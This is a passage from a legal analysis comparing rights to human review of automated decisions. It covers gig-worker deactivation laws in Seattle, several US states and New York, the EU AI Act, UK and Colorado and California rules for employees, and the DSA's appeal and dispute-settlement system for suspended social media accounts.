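The March ruling also mentions a stay, agreed between the companies and the city, that lasts until the appeals are finally resolved. Law360's *Uber Technologies Inc et al v. City of Seattle* records that the companies asked for a stay in January 2025, after losing in the district court. If the agreed stay covers enforcement of the disputed provisions, Seattle can't yet enforce them against Uber and Instacart.

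### The courier case in Seattle

If the courier in the invented example was delivering in Seattle when the order went missing, the ordinance covers her.

The platform will probably treat the missing order as theft, which counts as egregious misconduct. It can then block her on day 0 without warning, but must send her the reasons and records the same day. It might try to send only a summary, arguing that the customer's complaint is the sole basis for the block. She could reply that the platform also relied on its fraud flag and must show her the evidence behind the flag. The platform's best answer would be that the flag merely repeats the complaint, but it would then be admitting that it has very little evidence.

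The platform should finish investigating by day 14, when she will have lost 40 hours of paid work. If it can't show that she probably took the order, it has no basis for keeping her blocked. But if it investigated fairly and restored her access on time, it may have complied with the ordinance, and would then owe her nothing for those two weeks.

Suppose the investigation finds against her. She made her challenge on day 10, within the 90-day limit, and the platform must answer it by day 24, the same day as under the EU directive. By then she will have lost about 69 hours of work. She can go to court or arbitration from that day, if not sooner. If she proves that the deactivation was unlawful, she could recover her pay for those hours plus up to twice that amount, for a total of up to about 206 hours' pay. She could also recover compensation for any further time without access.

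If the platform instead treats the missing order as poor service, it must give her 14 days' notice. She could keep working until day 14 and might get an answer to her challenge ten days after the block began.

### Rules in four states

Other American rules range from a bare right to appeal to a ruling by a panel with an independent member.

Washington State's 2022 law on ride-hailing drivers has the strongest provisions for outside adjudication. It requires companies to agree on an appeals procedure with a driver resource centre, a non-profit that can represent drivers. If informal talks fail, a panel that includes a neutral third party decides whether the company had just cause for the deactivation, and can award back pay. The procedure covers only "eligible" deactivations, so some drivers cannot use it.

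Minnesota's 2024 law, also for ride-hailing drivers, leaves the decision with the company but gives drivers 30 days to ask for reconsideration. They can present their own account and witnesses.

California's Proposition 22, which voters approved in 2020, applies to both drivers and couriers. A company may end a worker's contract only on grounds listed in the contract and must provide an appeals process, but the company writes the contract and designs the process.

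In Massachusetts, the rule comes from a 2024 settlement between the state's attorney general and the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft, which agreed to let drivers appeal deactivations and to provide live chat support. The settlement guarantees drivers contact with a person, but not necessarily with the person who decides their appeal.

| Rule | Human reviewer | Deadline for an answer | Outside adjudication as part of the process |
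|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | A person able to reinstate the worker certifies the reply | 14 days | No, but the worker can then sue or complain to the city |
| Washington State | Yes, on the panel | 30 days for informal talks | Yes |
| Minnesota | Not specified | 15 days | No |
| California | Not specified | None | No |
| Massachusetts | Live support, but no clear rule for appeals | None announced | None announced |

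Of the four state rules, only California's would help the courier, because the other three protect only drivers who carry passengers. She could appeal in California on day 10, but the law does not specify when the platform must answer.

### New York City and the dispute over hearings

New York City tried to give ride-hailing drivers protections similar to Seattle's. Insurance Journal's *Uber Sues New York City Over ‘Reckless’ Driver Protection Law* (2026) explains that Local Law 52 would generally have required companies to show just cause or a genuine economic reason before dismissing a driver. Companies could still have removed drivers for fraud, account sharing or egregious misconduct, such as violence or sexual harassment. The city council passed the law in January 2026 over the veto of former mayor Eric Adams, who had said it would create an expensive and unwieldy bureaucracy.

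The law never took effect because federal judge Gregory Woods blocked it on 21 July, a week before it was due to start, at the request of Uber and Lyft. Wiessner (2026) reports in *Uber, Lyft Win Court Block on NYC Law Requiring Notice Before Firing* that Woods found the law was probably unconstitutional because it severely impaired the companies' existing contracts for the benefit of "a narrow class of drivers". It would have required 14 days' notice before deactivating a driver in most cases. It might also have forced the companies to take back drivers they had deactivated since 2019, solely because those drivers had not received such notice.

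The judge's concern about old cases is understandable, since a company could not have complied in 2019 with a notice rule that the city adopted seven years later. His point about the narrow class is less persuasive. Protection against wrongful dismissal directly helps only the few people who lose their jobs, but it also lets everyone else work with less fear of losing theirs.

The ruling is consistent with the Ninth Circuit's, because the Seattle case was about speech and vagueness rather than existing contracts. But it gives companies another argument to try against deactivation laws elsewhere. Seattle's ordinance may be less vulnerable to that argument because it does not cover deactivations from before it took effect.

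The companies' main objection is safety. According to Wiessner, Uber and Lyft said the New York law would keep unsafe drivers on the road, including some accused of sexual misconduct, and would damage the companies' reputations. Insurance Journal reports that Uber also warned of "kangaroo" proceedings. The exception for egregious misconduct addresses part of the safety objection, but it does not help a company that has received a serious complaint and cannot prove it, a problem Uber also had in the Australian cases.

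Some objections are more about the cost and principle of regulation than about passengers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby that supported the companies in the Seattle appeal, objects that the city compels businesses to announce policies and make disclosures of the city's choosing.

KIRO 7's *Rideshare drivers want a fair hearing before losing their jobs* (2026), a report by the Economic Hardship Reporting Project and Capital & Main, reports that drivers want a hearing before they lose access to the platform, not only an appeal afterwards. In September, unions and workers' rights groups asked the federal appeals court in New York to lift the block on Local Law 52, according to Law360's *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law*. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

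New York City also has a separate law that would require companies to be more open about why they remove delivery workers. Uber, Instacart and Amazon are suing over that law too, Lebowitz (2026) reported in November in *Mamdani Administration Battling Yet Another Suit By Delivery Apps Fighting Worker Protections*.

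## Review rights of employees and job applicants

Ordinary employers also use software to rank job applicants, score staff and select people for discipline. A nurse or warehouse worker who loses a job this way cannot use the laws on platform work and must rely on general laws on AI, privacy and employment. Several of the general laws that would help have not taken effect yet.

### How common the software is

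In a 2025 OECD survey, 6,047 managers in six countries described the software their firms use to manage staff. According to Wolters Kluwer, 90% of the American managers worked at firms with at least one "algorithmic management" tool. The average for the European countries was 79%.

The survey counted everything from scheduling programs to systems that monitor messages, so these figures are a poor guide to how often software contributes to a dismissal. The figures for tools that evaluate performance are more relevant. About 35% of the European managers said their firms had such a tool, and the share ranged from 27% in Italy to 40% in France. In Japan it was 11%.

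TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, notes in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025) that the survey respondents were mid-level managers. Such managers may not know what the personnel department uses to screen applicants, so the survey is probably more informative about supervision than about hiring. Nearly two-thirds of those whose firms used the tools had at least one concern about whether the tools were trustworthy, and managers like these are often the people who would have to overrule a bad score.

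### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classifies software as high-risk if employers use it to select applicants, decide on promotion or dismissal, or monitor and evaluate staff. Software that only does a narrow or preparatory task can be exempt from this classification, unless it profiles people.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The employer must also tell staff and their representatives before using such a system at work, and must tell applicants if the system helps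 to make decisions about them.

Neither article gives a rejected applicant the right to request a review of her case. One well-trained person supervising a system that ranks thousands of applications could satisfy both articles without ever opening the rejected applicant's file.

Article 86 gives the individual only a right to an explanation. It applies if the employer made a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, so it includes decisions that a manager made with a system's support. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

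An applicant might learn that the software marked her down for a three-year gap in her work history, and that the recruiter interviewed only the top fifty candidates. If she spent those years caring for a child, the explanation could support a discrimination claim. But Article 86 does not require the employer to reconsider the decision and sets no deadline for the explanation. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so a deactivated courier would normally use the Platform Work Directive instead.

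The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through a package of amendments that Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates to 27 July. The rules for employment systems will now start on 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A separate Digital Omnibus, which would rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR, is still a proposal.

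Workers probably also have to wait until December 2027 for the right to an explanation under Article 86, because that right covers only high-risk systems and the delay applies to systems classified as high-risk. A worker could still argue that she has had the right since August, because Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main high-risk rules.

Even then, many employers may be exempt. Article 111(2) largely exempts systems that were on the market before the rules begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Cuatrecasas notes that the amendments also clarify this grace period. A firm that installs ranking software in November 2027 and never significantly changes it could therefore avoid the new duties for years. However, software companies update their products so often that the exemption may not last long.

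The amendments also weakened a duty to train the people who use AI. Employers previously had to ensure that staff understood AI well enough, and now have to support them in improving their understanding. ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence* reports that the European Trade Union Confederation criticised this change. Article 26 separately requires overseers to be competent, which matters more to a dismissed worker, but that requirement does not apply until 2027.

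National market surveillance authorities, which also check product safety, will enforce most of these rules. Anyone can complain to them. Fines for breaking Article 26 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Act doesn't list Article 86 among the provisions that carry this fine, so the penalty for ignoring a request for an explanation depends on national law.

### Britain's test of meaningful human involvement

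The British drivers who sued Uber and Ola in Amsterdam relied on Article 22 of the GDPR. Since 5 February 2026, people in Britain have had to rely on its replacement, in section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The replacement protects applicants, employees and self-employed couriers.

Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone who applies the test must consider how much the decision relied on profiling, which means using software to evaluate personal characteristics such as performance or reliability. Suppose software draws up a list of dismissals from productivity scores and a warehouse manager signs it. The more the scores determined who was on the list, the harder it is for the employer to argue that her signature was meaningful involvement. This reasoning resembles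 that of the EU Court of Justice in *SCHUFA*, which British courts may consider but do not have to follow. But the Act does not specify how much weight to give profiling, and a court could find that a manager who read each file was meaningfully involved even if she agreed with every score.

Ministers can settle such questions by regulation if both houses of Parliament approve. They could decide, for example, that a manager's signature alone is never enough or is always enough.

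The Act also reverses the default in the EU's Article 22, which prohibits solely automated decisions with few exceptions. In Britain, an employer may now automate most significant decisions if it provides safeguards. Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* counts this among the most material departures from the EU's privacy law since Brexit. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, such as health records. For example, an employer could not easily let software use sickness records to dismiss people for their absences.

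The safeguards, which include human intervention and a way to contest the outcome, are much the same as those the GDPR requires when a company relies on the contract exception. The Act does not require the person who intervenes to have any training or independence. If a manager was meaningfully involved from the start, the employer does not have to provide these safeguards.

Section 80 sets no deadline for human intervention, although ministers could add one. The general one-month limit for requests under data protection law probably applies. The National Law Review says an employer must acknowledge an employee's formal data protection complaint within 30 days and resolve it without undue delay. The employee can also complain to the data protection regulator or claim compensation in court. For an employee with enough service, an employment tribunal is often a better option because it can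 examine whether the dismissal itself was fair.

### Colorado's appeal and its replacement

In 2024 Colorado passed Senate Bill 24-205, one of the first broad American laws on AI. It gave people a right to appeal an adverse decision about something important, such as a job, if an AI system had made the decision or been a substantial factor in it. The appeal had to allow for human review if technically feasible, unless an appeal would be against the person's interests, for example because a delay might endanger their life.

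Nobody ever used this right, because the legislature replaced the law before it took effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a senator introduced the replacement bill on 1 May and the governor signed it on 14 May. The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

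The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the duty to take steps against algorithmic discrimination but keeps a form of the right to appeal. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* describes the change as turning the right to appeal into a more detailed right to human review.

These requirements for reviewers are better detailed than any in the EU directive. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, and understand the main factors behind the system's output. The reviewer may not "default to the system output" and must consider the relevant primary evidence that is available. For a warehouse worker with a low productivity score, the reviewer would have to look beyond the score to the scanner records, and perhaps to the broken conveyor belt that slowed the worker down.

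Employers have to provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which is the weak point of this right. The 2024 law's test was technical feasibility, and it is nearly always feasible for a person to read a file. Commercial reasonableness depends on cost, so an employer has a fairly good argument against providing review to 2,000 rejected applicants, but not to a single dismissed employee.

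The law applies if software "materially influenced" the adverse decision, meaning that its output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring the person. The law therefore covers decisions that people make with the help of software, but someone has to establish that the output made a difference, which workers can rarely prove.

The state's attorney general addressed this in rules he adopted on 19 November. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, explains that the rules presume a score or ranking influenced a hiring decision if the employer looked at it before or while deciding. The employer can rebut this with evidence about what else the recruiter considered, how much time she had and whether she was free to disagree. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal similarly expected Uber to show that its employees had influenced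 the outcome.

In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the presumption should be narrower, to match the statute. The objection has some merit, because a recruiter can see a score and ignore it. But the recruiter knows whether she ignored it and the applicant does not, so it makes sense for the employer to produce the evidence.

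According to the law firm Seyfarth, an August draft of the rules required that the reviewer be someone other than the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate where feasible, and that the reviewer be able to conduct the review without the software's help. The draft also listed factors for deciding what is commercially reasonable. The attorney general's office revised the draft in October before adopting the final version.

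An employer has 30 days after an adverse decision to describe the decision and the software's role in it, and to explain how to request a review. A dismissed employee might therefore not learn that she can request a review until 30 days after her dismissal. The Act sets no deadline for the review itself.

The law excludes many people. It covers work only if there is, or may be, an employer-employee relationship, so it would not cover the self-employed courier in the invented example. It also excludes activities related to fraud prevention technology. If a shop dismisses a cashier because software flagged her refunds as suspicious, the shop could argue that this exclusion applies. She could reply that the exclusion is only for controls that the law requires, but the wording is unclear.

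Only the attorney general can enforce these rights. Until 2030, he must normally give an employer 60 days to fix a violation before he takes action, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. For the first year, the legislature budgeted $46,190 and assumed that his department would need 0.4 of an extra full-time employee. He has also said he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw complains that this promise is not binding and that businesses cannot plan around it. It also offers workers little reassurance, since he is unlikely to pursue an employer for ignoring one person's request.

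### California's privacy rules

The California Privacy Protection Agency sets the state's rules on automated decision-making technology. Businesses that use the technology for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027, the same day as in Colorado, according to the agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

California's rules apply to technology that replaces or "substantially replace[s]" human decision-making, according to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*. They do not apply if there was human involvement, which requires a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to decide otherwise. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the Colorado and California thresholds "vastly different".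 If a recruiter who meets California's requirements reads an applicant's score, studies her CV and rejects her, Colorado presumes that its law applies, while California's rules do not apply.

California's rules cover some people whom Colorado's leave out. They apply to hiring, assignment of work, pay, promotion, suspension and termination, and they include independent contractors. The courier might therefore be able to use them if a platform's software closed her account without human involvement. But the underlying privacy law generally covers only for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue, so it does not protect a city's employees or the staff of a small restaurant.

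A covered business must tell people beforehand that it uses the technology and let them opt out. This right is awkward for job applicants, who have to decide before they know whether the software will put them at a disadvantage. They may also suspect that a recruiter will read opted-out applications last, although retaliation is illegal. An employee who has already lost her job gains nothing from opting out.

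A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a qualified human reviewer who can reverse the decision, according to the National Law Review. An appeal is better for most workers because they can use it after something has gone wrong. But the business chooses which to offer, so a worker cannot insist on an appeal if her employer prefers the opt-out.

Some people get neither. A separate exception covers hiring decisions if the employer uses the software only to assess how well applicants could do the job, and if it works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The National Law Review also lists an exception for software used exclusively to prevent fraud, detect security incidents or ensure physical safety. If a platform's fraud system blocked the courier by itself, the platform would surely rely on that exception.

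An opt-out must take effect within 15 business days. An appeal probably falls under the general timetable for privacy requests, which gives a business 45 days, extendable to 90. The privacy agency and the state's attorney general enforce the rules, and workers cannot sue over violations.

### California's law on automated discipline and dismissal

California's legislature also tried to regulate dismissals directly when it passed Senate Bill 7 in September 2025. The bill, which supporters called the No Robo Bosses Act, covered hiring, promotion, discipline and termination. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month. HR Dive reports that he objected to notification requirements for "even the most innocuous tools" and thought it failed to address actual misuse.

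The same senator, Jerry McNerney, later introduced a narrower bill, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that unions had told the governor his treatment of nine AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president, and that he signed seven of them. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027. Its final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), does not cover hiring.

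An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies primarily on one, it must have a human reviewer "corroborate" the decision. If the reviewer can't do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employer must give the employee the decision together with a written notice stating that it relied primarily on software and that a human corroborated the output, and naming a person the employee can contact. The employee can then ask for a description of their own data that the system used.

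This is a human decision requirement with an added check, and it gives the employee no right to a review afterwards. The check may also be weak, because someone asked to corroborate a decision will tend to look for support, and the law lets the reviewer use the same data that produced the output. Johnson describes Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls for the health company Kaiser Permanente and whose hoarse voice has caused her trouble with software that scores her empathy. If her employer wanted to discipline her over a low score, a reviewer who looked only at the software's measurements of her voice might well confirm it, while one who listened to what she told the patients might not.

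Most employees in California work "at will", which means the employer can dismiss them without giving a reason, as long as the real reason isn't illegal. An employer that cannot corroborate a score is not allowed to use it, but may still be able to dismiss the employee without explaining why.

If an employee can show that her employer used software for the decision, the employer must prove in any enforcement case either that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules.

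SB 947 originally protected more people. The Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026) shows that the bill still covered deactivation in June. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show what the legislature removed.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Workers | Employees |
| Decisions | Discipline, termination and deactivation | Discipline and termination |
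| Data on request | Copy of the last 12 months of data | Description of the data |
| Lawsuits by individuals | Yes | No |
| Labor Commissioner | Must enforce the law | May enforce it |

A courier could still try to rely on the definition of "employ", which includes to "engage" someone to work. The word "deactivation" also remains in the clause on the burden of proof, apparently by oversight. But the argument would probably fail, because a court would see that the legislature deliberately removed deactivation from the main rules, and because Proposition 22 generally treats app-based drivers and couriers as independent contractors.

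The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, which carries a civil penalty of $500 per violation, less than many employees earn in a week. The law does not apply to an employer whose collective agreement expressly waives it and protects staff from algorithmic management in some other way.

### The five laws compared

| Law and start date | Trigger | Supported decisions | Deadline | Enforcement |
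|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 86, probably December 2027 | Significant decision based on a high-risk system's output | Covered | None for the explanation, and no review | Market surveillance authorities |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act, in force | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Not covered | Probably one month | Data protection regulator and courts |
| Colorado SB 26-189, 1 January 2027 | Adverse decision that software materially influenced | Covered | 30 days for the notice, none for the review | Attorney general |
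| California privacy rules, 1 January 2027 | Significant decision without human involvement | Not covered | Probably 45 to 90 days for an appeal | Privacy agency and attorney general |
| California SB 947, 1 July 2027 | Discipline or dismissal based solely or primarily on software | Covered if the employer relied primarily on software | Notice with the decision, and no later review | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors |

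Only Colorado gives people a right to have a human review a decision that an automated system supported, and only Colorado makes that review depend on what is commercially reasonable.

### Whether platform workers' rights should extend to everyone

If a delivery company in Milan closes a courier's account after an employee consults a fraud score, the Platform Work Directive entitles the courier to written reasons the same day and, if she requests a review, an answer within two weeks. Even after 2027, the AI Act will not give a comparable review to a warehouse worker in the same city whose manager dismisses her after consulting a productivity score.

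Wolters Kluwer finds such differences hard to justify. It argues that people need an explanation and a genuine review because software has shaped a decision about their livelihood and they know little about the data or criteria behind it, which can happen in a warehouse as easily as on a platform. The argument draws on legal scholar Guy Davidov's view that the scope of labour law should depend on the vulnerabilities it exists to address, mainly workers' dependence on an employer and subordination to it. On this reasoning, the ILO's Convention No. 193 could serve as a model for other workplaces.

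The ILO's 2011 convention on domestic workers covered a single occupation, but it addressed concerns that the ILO later took up for workers in general, including violence and harassment. This precedent makes it plausible that rules for platforms will spread to other workers, though it doesn't show that they should.

David Cabrelli, another labour law scholar, argues that labour law has several justifications, not just one kind of vulnerability. Similar problems therefore do not always call for the same safeguard, as the post concedes. A lawmaker might reasonably treat two groups differently if, for one of them, software plays a smaller part in decisions, less is at stake, or people already have another way to appeal.

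In much of Europe, employees can usually contest a dismissal before a court or tribunal, which is a good reason to treat their review rights differently from those of platform workers. Such an appeal protects an employee more than a second look by the employer's own staff. A quick internal review would still help, because a manager can correct a misread timesheet in a day, while a tribunal can take months.

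This reason mostly does not apply in the United States. An employee in Denver whose employer can dismiss her at will is in much the same position as a courier whose contract lets the platform end it for any reason. A courier in Seattle is better off than that employee, because the platform has to prove that she broke a reasonable rule. It is difficult to defend giving the courier more protection than the employee who packs the groceries she delivers.

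A platform courier may have no manager and learn from an app that she has lost her work, while an employee can usually at least ask her supervisor what happened. This difference matters less where the supervisor knows only the employee's score, as may happen in a call centre or a large warehouse.

Job applicants have the fewest rights, since dismissal law does not protect someone the employer never hired. Discrimination law covers applicants, but it does not help one whom the software rejected because it misread her nursing licence as expired. A review would help her more than almost anyone, but offering one to every rejected applicant would take a great deal of staff time. If an employer rejected 950 of 1,000 applicants and spent ten minutes on each review, the reviews would take about 158 hours, or four weeks of full-time work for one vacancy, and many employers would respond by cutting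 each review to ten seconds.

A cheaper approach would be to tell rejected applicants which facts the software relied on and require a human review if someone points to a specific mistake. The nurse would send a copy of her licence, and a recruiter would only have to check the date. Colorado comes close by giving applicants a right to correct inaccurate data after an adverse decision. However, the right does not cover "opinions, predictions, scores", so an applicant cannot demand that the employer correct a prediction that she will leave within a year.

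## Review of suspended social media accounts in the EU

If Instagram or TikTok suspends someone's account in the EU, that person can take the dispute to an independent body that specialises in such cases. The Platform Work Directive gives a blocked courier no equivalent right. The user's right comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, an EU regulation on online services that has applied in full since February 2024. As a regulation, the DSA binds companies directly, so users don't have to wait for national laws.

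### Reasons and the right to complain

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act applies when a company removes or hides a post, stops payments, or suspends or closes an account because something the user posted is illegal or breaks the company's terms. The company must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons by the time the restriction starts. The statement must set out the facts, the rule the user broke, how to challenge the decision, and whether software found the content or made the decision.

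In practice, many users don't get the statement of reasons that the DSA requires. Fran Soza Martínez, a journalist in Berlin, discovered in May that Meta had blocked the Instagram accounts of his podcast and of an equipment rental project because it had suspended his linked Facebook account. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Metas Willkür unterworfen* that Meta's email gave no specific reason. When Soza Martínez followed the link to appeal, a message told him that Meta was checking his documents, although he had not submitted any. Meta says it gives reasons as the DSA requires.

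Under Article 20, the user has at least six months after learning of the decision to complain to the platform, free of charge. The platform must handle the complaint in a "timely" manner, but the DSA does not set a specific number of days. If the complaint shows that the restriction was unjustified, the platform must reverse it without undue delay.

Until now, Facebook and Instagram users have not been able to attach evidence to a complaint, such as proof that they own a page. Meta has promised a text box and up to three attachments. On 30 November the Commission made these promises binding and gave Meta four months to fulfil them (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Martha Dimitratou, who runs the campaign group Repro Uncensored, also wants deadlines for lifting wrongful suspensions and an explanation of who will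 examine the evidence. In *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, Ströbele Romero (2026) doubts that a text box and an attachment will be enough.

### Whether a person must decide the complaint

The DSA allows software to impose the original restriction without human involvement, but Article 22 of the GDPR may still prohibit this if the effect on the user is serious enough. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), even a system that chooses which posts to show someone may sometimes make a "decision" under Article 22. Closing an account that provides a person's income should therefore qualify more easily as a decision.

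The DSA requires platforms to decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not by automated means alone. Because the ban on purely automated means applies to the decisions on complaints, the better reading is that a person must contribute to each one, though the DSA does not specify how much. A platform could read the rule more loosely, as allowing software to decide ordinary complaints while a few employees monitor its error rate.

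Meta announced in March that AI systems would make more moderation decisions and that people would play a central role in the most critical ones, such as appeals against deactivation. Ströbele Romero asked whether a human was guaranteed to oversee each appeal, and how an appeal could work if the system that suspended the account also assessed it, but Meta did not answer. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that users can often appeal a wrongful ban only through more AI.

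Companies as large as these platforms could have people read every complaint, though it would be expensive and they might object that there are too many. EU users appealed 165 million decisions in about two years. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take 5.5 million hours, or roughly 1,600 people working full time for two years, spread across all the platforms. Two minutes may be enough to review a deleted comment, but probably not an account with years of posts.

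### The independent dispute bodies

Under Article 21, a user can take the dispute to any certified body that handles the platform, language and subject concerned, and does not have to complain to the platform first. National regulators certify these bodies, which must be independent and have relevant expertise. A body must normally decide within 90 days, or 180 if the dispute is highly complex. The user can still go to court.

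The platform must engage in good faith with the out-of-court dispute body but does not have to follow its ruling. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) reports that lawmakers made rulings non-binding because experts feared that binding ones would privatise the courts. The paper counts eleven certified bodies, all currently free for users. The platform pays the body's fee even if the user loses.

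Sullivan and his co-authors, who coordinate a working group of platforms on these disputes, argue that free access to dispute bodies rewards quantity over quality. The idea for the system came partly from a laboratory experiment that recreated content moderation as a game. Moderation became more accurate when participants could appeal to an outside body, but they had to pay a significant fee, refunded only if they won. The DSA allows dispute bodies to charge users a nominal fee, but the bodies compete for users, and the last one to charge, in Hungary, dropped its fee of about €10 in March.

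A small refundable fee might discourage hopeless complaints. But the experiment also made rulings binding on the platform, unlike the DSA, so if the real system works less well, the lack of a fee may not be the main reason. A fee would also be a greater obstacle for someone who has just lost the account they earn money from.

The most serious problem for suspended users is that the bodies often do not see the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. If nothing arrives within 30 days, it may make a "default decision" in the user's favour. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 5,000 eligible disputes over account suspensions by the end of March 2026. Appeals Centre Europe had received the content and based its decision on it in fewer than 150 of them. Meta accounted for over 4,600 of the disputes and supplied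 the content in fewer than 100.

The Centre says platforms sometimes claim they cannot find the content. *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (Hughes, 2026) calls on platforms to "try harder" with suspensions. Hughes runs the Centre, but its figures support the complaint. When a user wins by default, nobody has examined the facts, and the platform is free to ignore the ruling.

Platforms differ greatly in how often they follow rulings. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports figures from User Rights, a dispute settlement body in Berlin where two of them work. TikTok handled the content as the body recommended in almost 90% of cases, and Meta in about 13%. Users got the result they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok and in under 7% against Meta.

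Each body also chooses which disputes it takes. Appeals Centre Europe, for example, excludes hacked accounts and impersonation. Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), an Irish body that opened in September, handles suspensions only if the platform based them on illegal content. This rule probably excludes most suspensions, because platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms.

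The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA* summarises a study done for the Commission that identified five problem areas, including the exchange of case information and the implementation of rulings. The Commission published the study on 13 November and is discussing the dispute settlement system with the largest platforms.

### How often complaints succeed

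Platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed to them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The announcement does not give the total number of restrictions or the share that software decided alone. The European Commission's *The impact of the Digital Services Act on digital platforms* describes a public database to which platforms must send their statements of reasons. The database records how far each decision was automated.

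However, the platforms fill in these records themselves, and a platform may be able to label a decision only partly automated after just a quick click by an employee. *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, argues that the DSA's transparency rules provide no meaningful insight into moderation decisions.

The dispute bodies' success rates depend heavily on which cases they count.

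| Decisions | Number | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Internal complaints, all platforms, about two years | 165 million | 30% |
| Dispute bodies, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, first half of 2025 | Over 1,800 disputes | 52% of closed cases |
| Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025 to March 2026, all decisions | About 10,300 | 88% |
| The same, only if it reviewed the content | About 2,900 | 59% |
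| The same, only account suspensions with content | Under 150 | 35% |
| User Rights, 2025, all concluded cases | Not given | 84.4% |
| The same, only cases with a substantive legal review | Not given | 72.1% |

The difference between 88% and 59% at Appeals Centre Europe comes from default decisions. The 59% also includes complaints from people who wanted a platform to remove someone else's post, which succeeded more often than complaints about suspensions. The 35% figure is the most relevant comparison for a deactivated courier, but it is based on the fewest cases.

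The approval rate for appeals can depend on whether duplicates are counted. According to Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters*, the blogging service Tumblr approved 42% of users' appeals in the second half of 2025, or 47% excluding duplicates.

### What reversal rates can and cannot show

People who complain are not a random sample of those a platform has restricted. Suppose a platform suspends 100,000 accounts, 5,000 of the owners complain, and 30% of them succeed. The platform has then reversed 1,500 suspensions, or 1.5% of the total. Neither 30% nor 1.5% is a reliable estimate of the share of all suspensions that were mistakes. Many of the other 95,000 owners may be spammers who know they have no case, and some may be innocent people who did not understand the notice or thought complaining was pointless.

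The rate also depends on the reviewers. If they upheld every suspension without examining it, no complaint would succeed and the platform would appear to make no mistakes. A rate of 30% suggests that the internal systems do more than confirm the original decisions, but reviewers can also restore accounts wrongly.

The 35% rate for suspensions may also be unrepresentative because platforms decide which files to send. The true rate could be much higher if they mostly send files in which the violation is obvious, and either higher or lower if they send whatever they can find most easily.

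To estimate how often platforms wrongly suspend accounts, a regulator could take a random sample of all suspensions, including those nobody appealed, and have people reassess them without knowing the original decision. These reviewers would need the full evidence, which the dispute bodies have struggled to obtain.

### Compared with a deactivated worker

| | Suspended user under the DSA | Blocked worker under the Platform Work Directive |
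|---|---|---|
| Original decision | Software may take it, subject to the GDPR | A human must take it |
| Time to object | At least six months | No limit in the directive |
| Reply from the platform | No fixed deadline | Two weeks |
| Who handles the objection | Qualified staff must supervise, and software may not decide alone | Probably a human, with no stated qualifications |
| Outside the platform | Specialised bodies, free at present, with non-binding rulings | A court, tribunal or other body, depending on the country |

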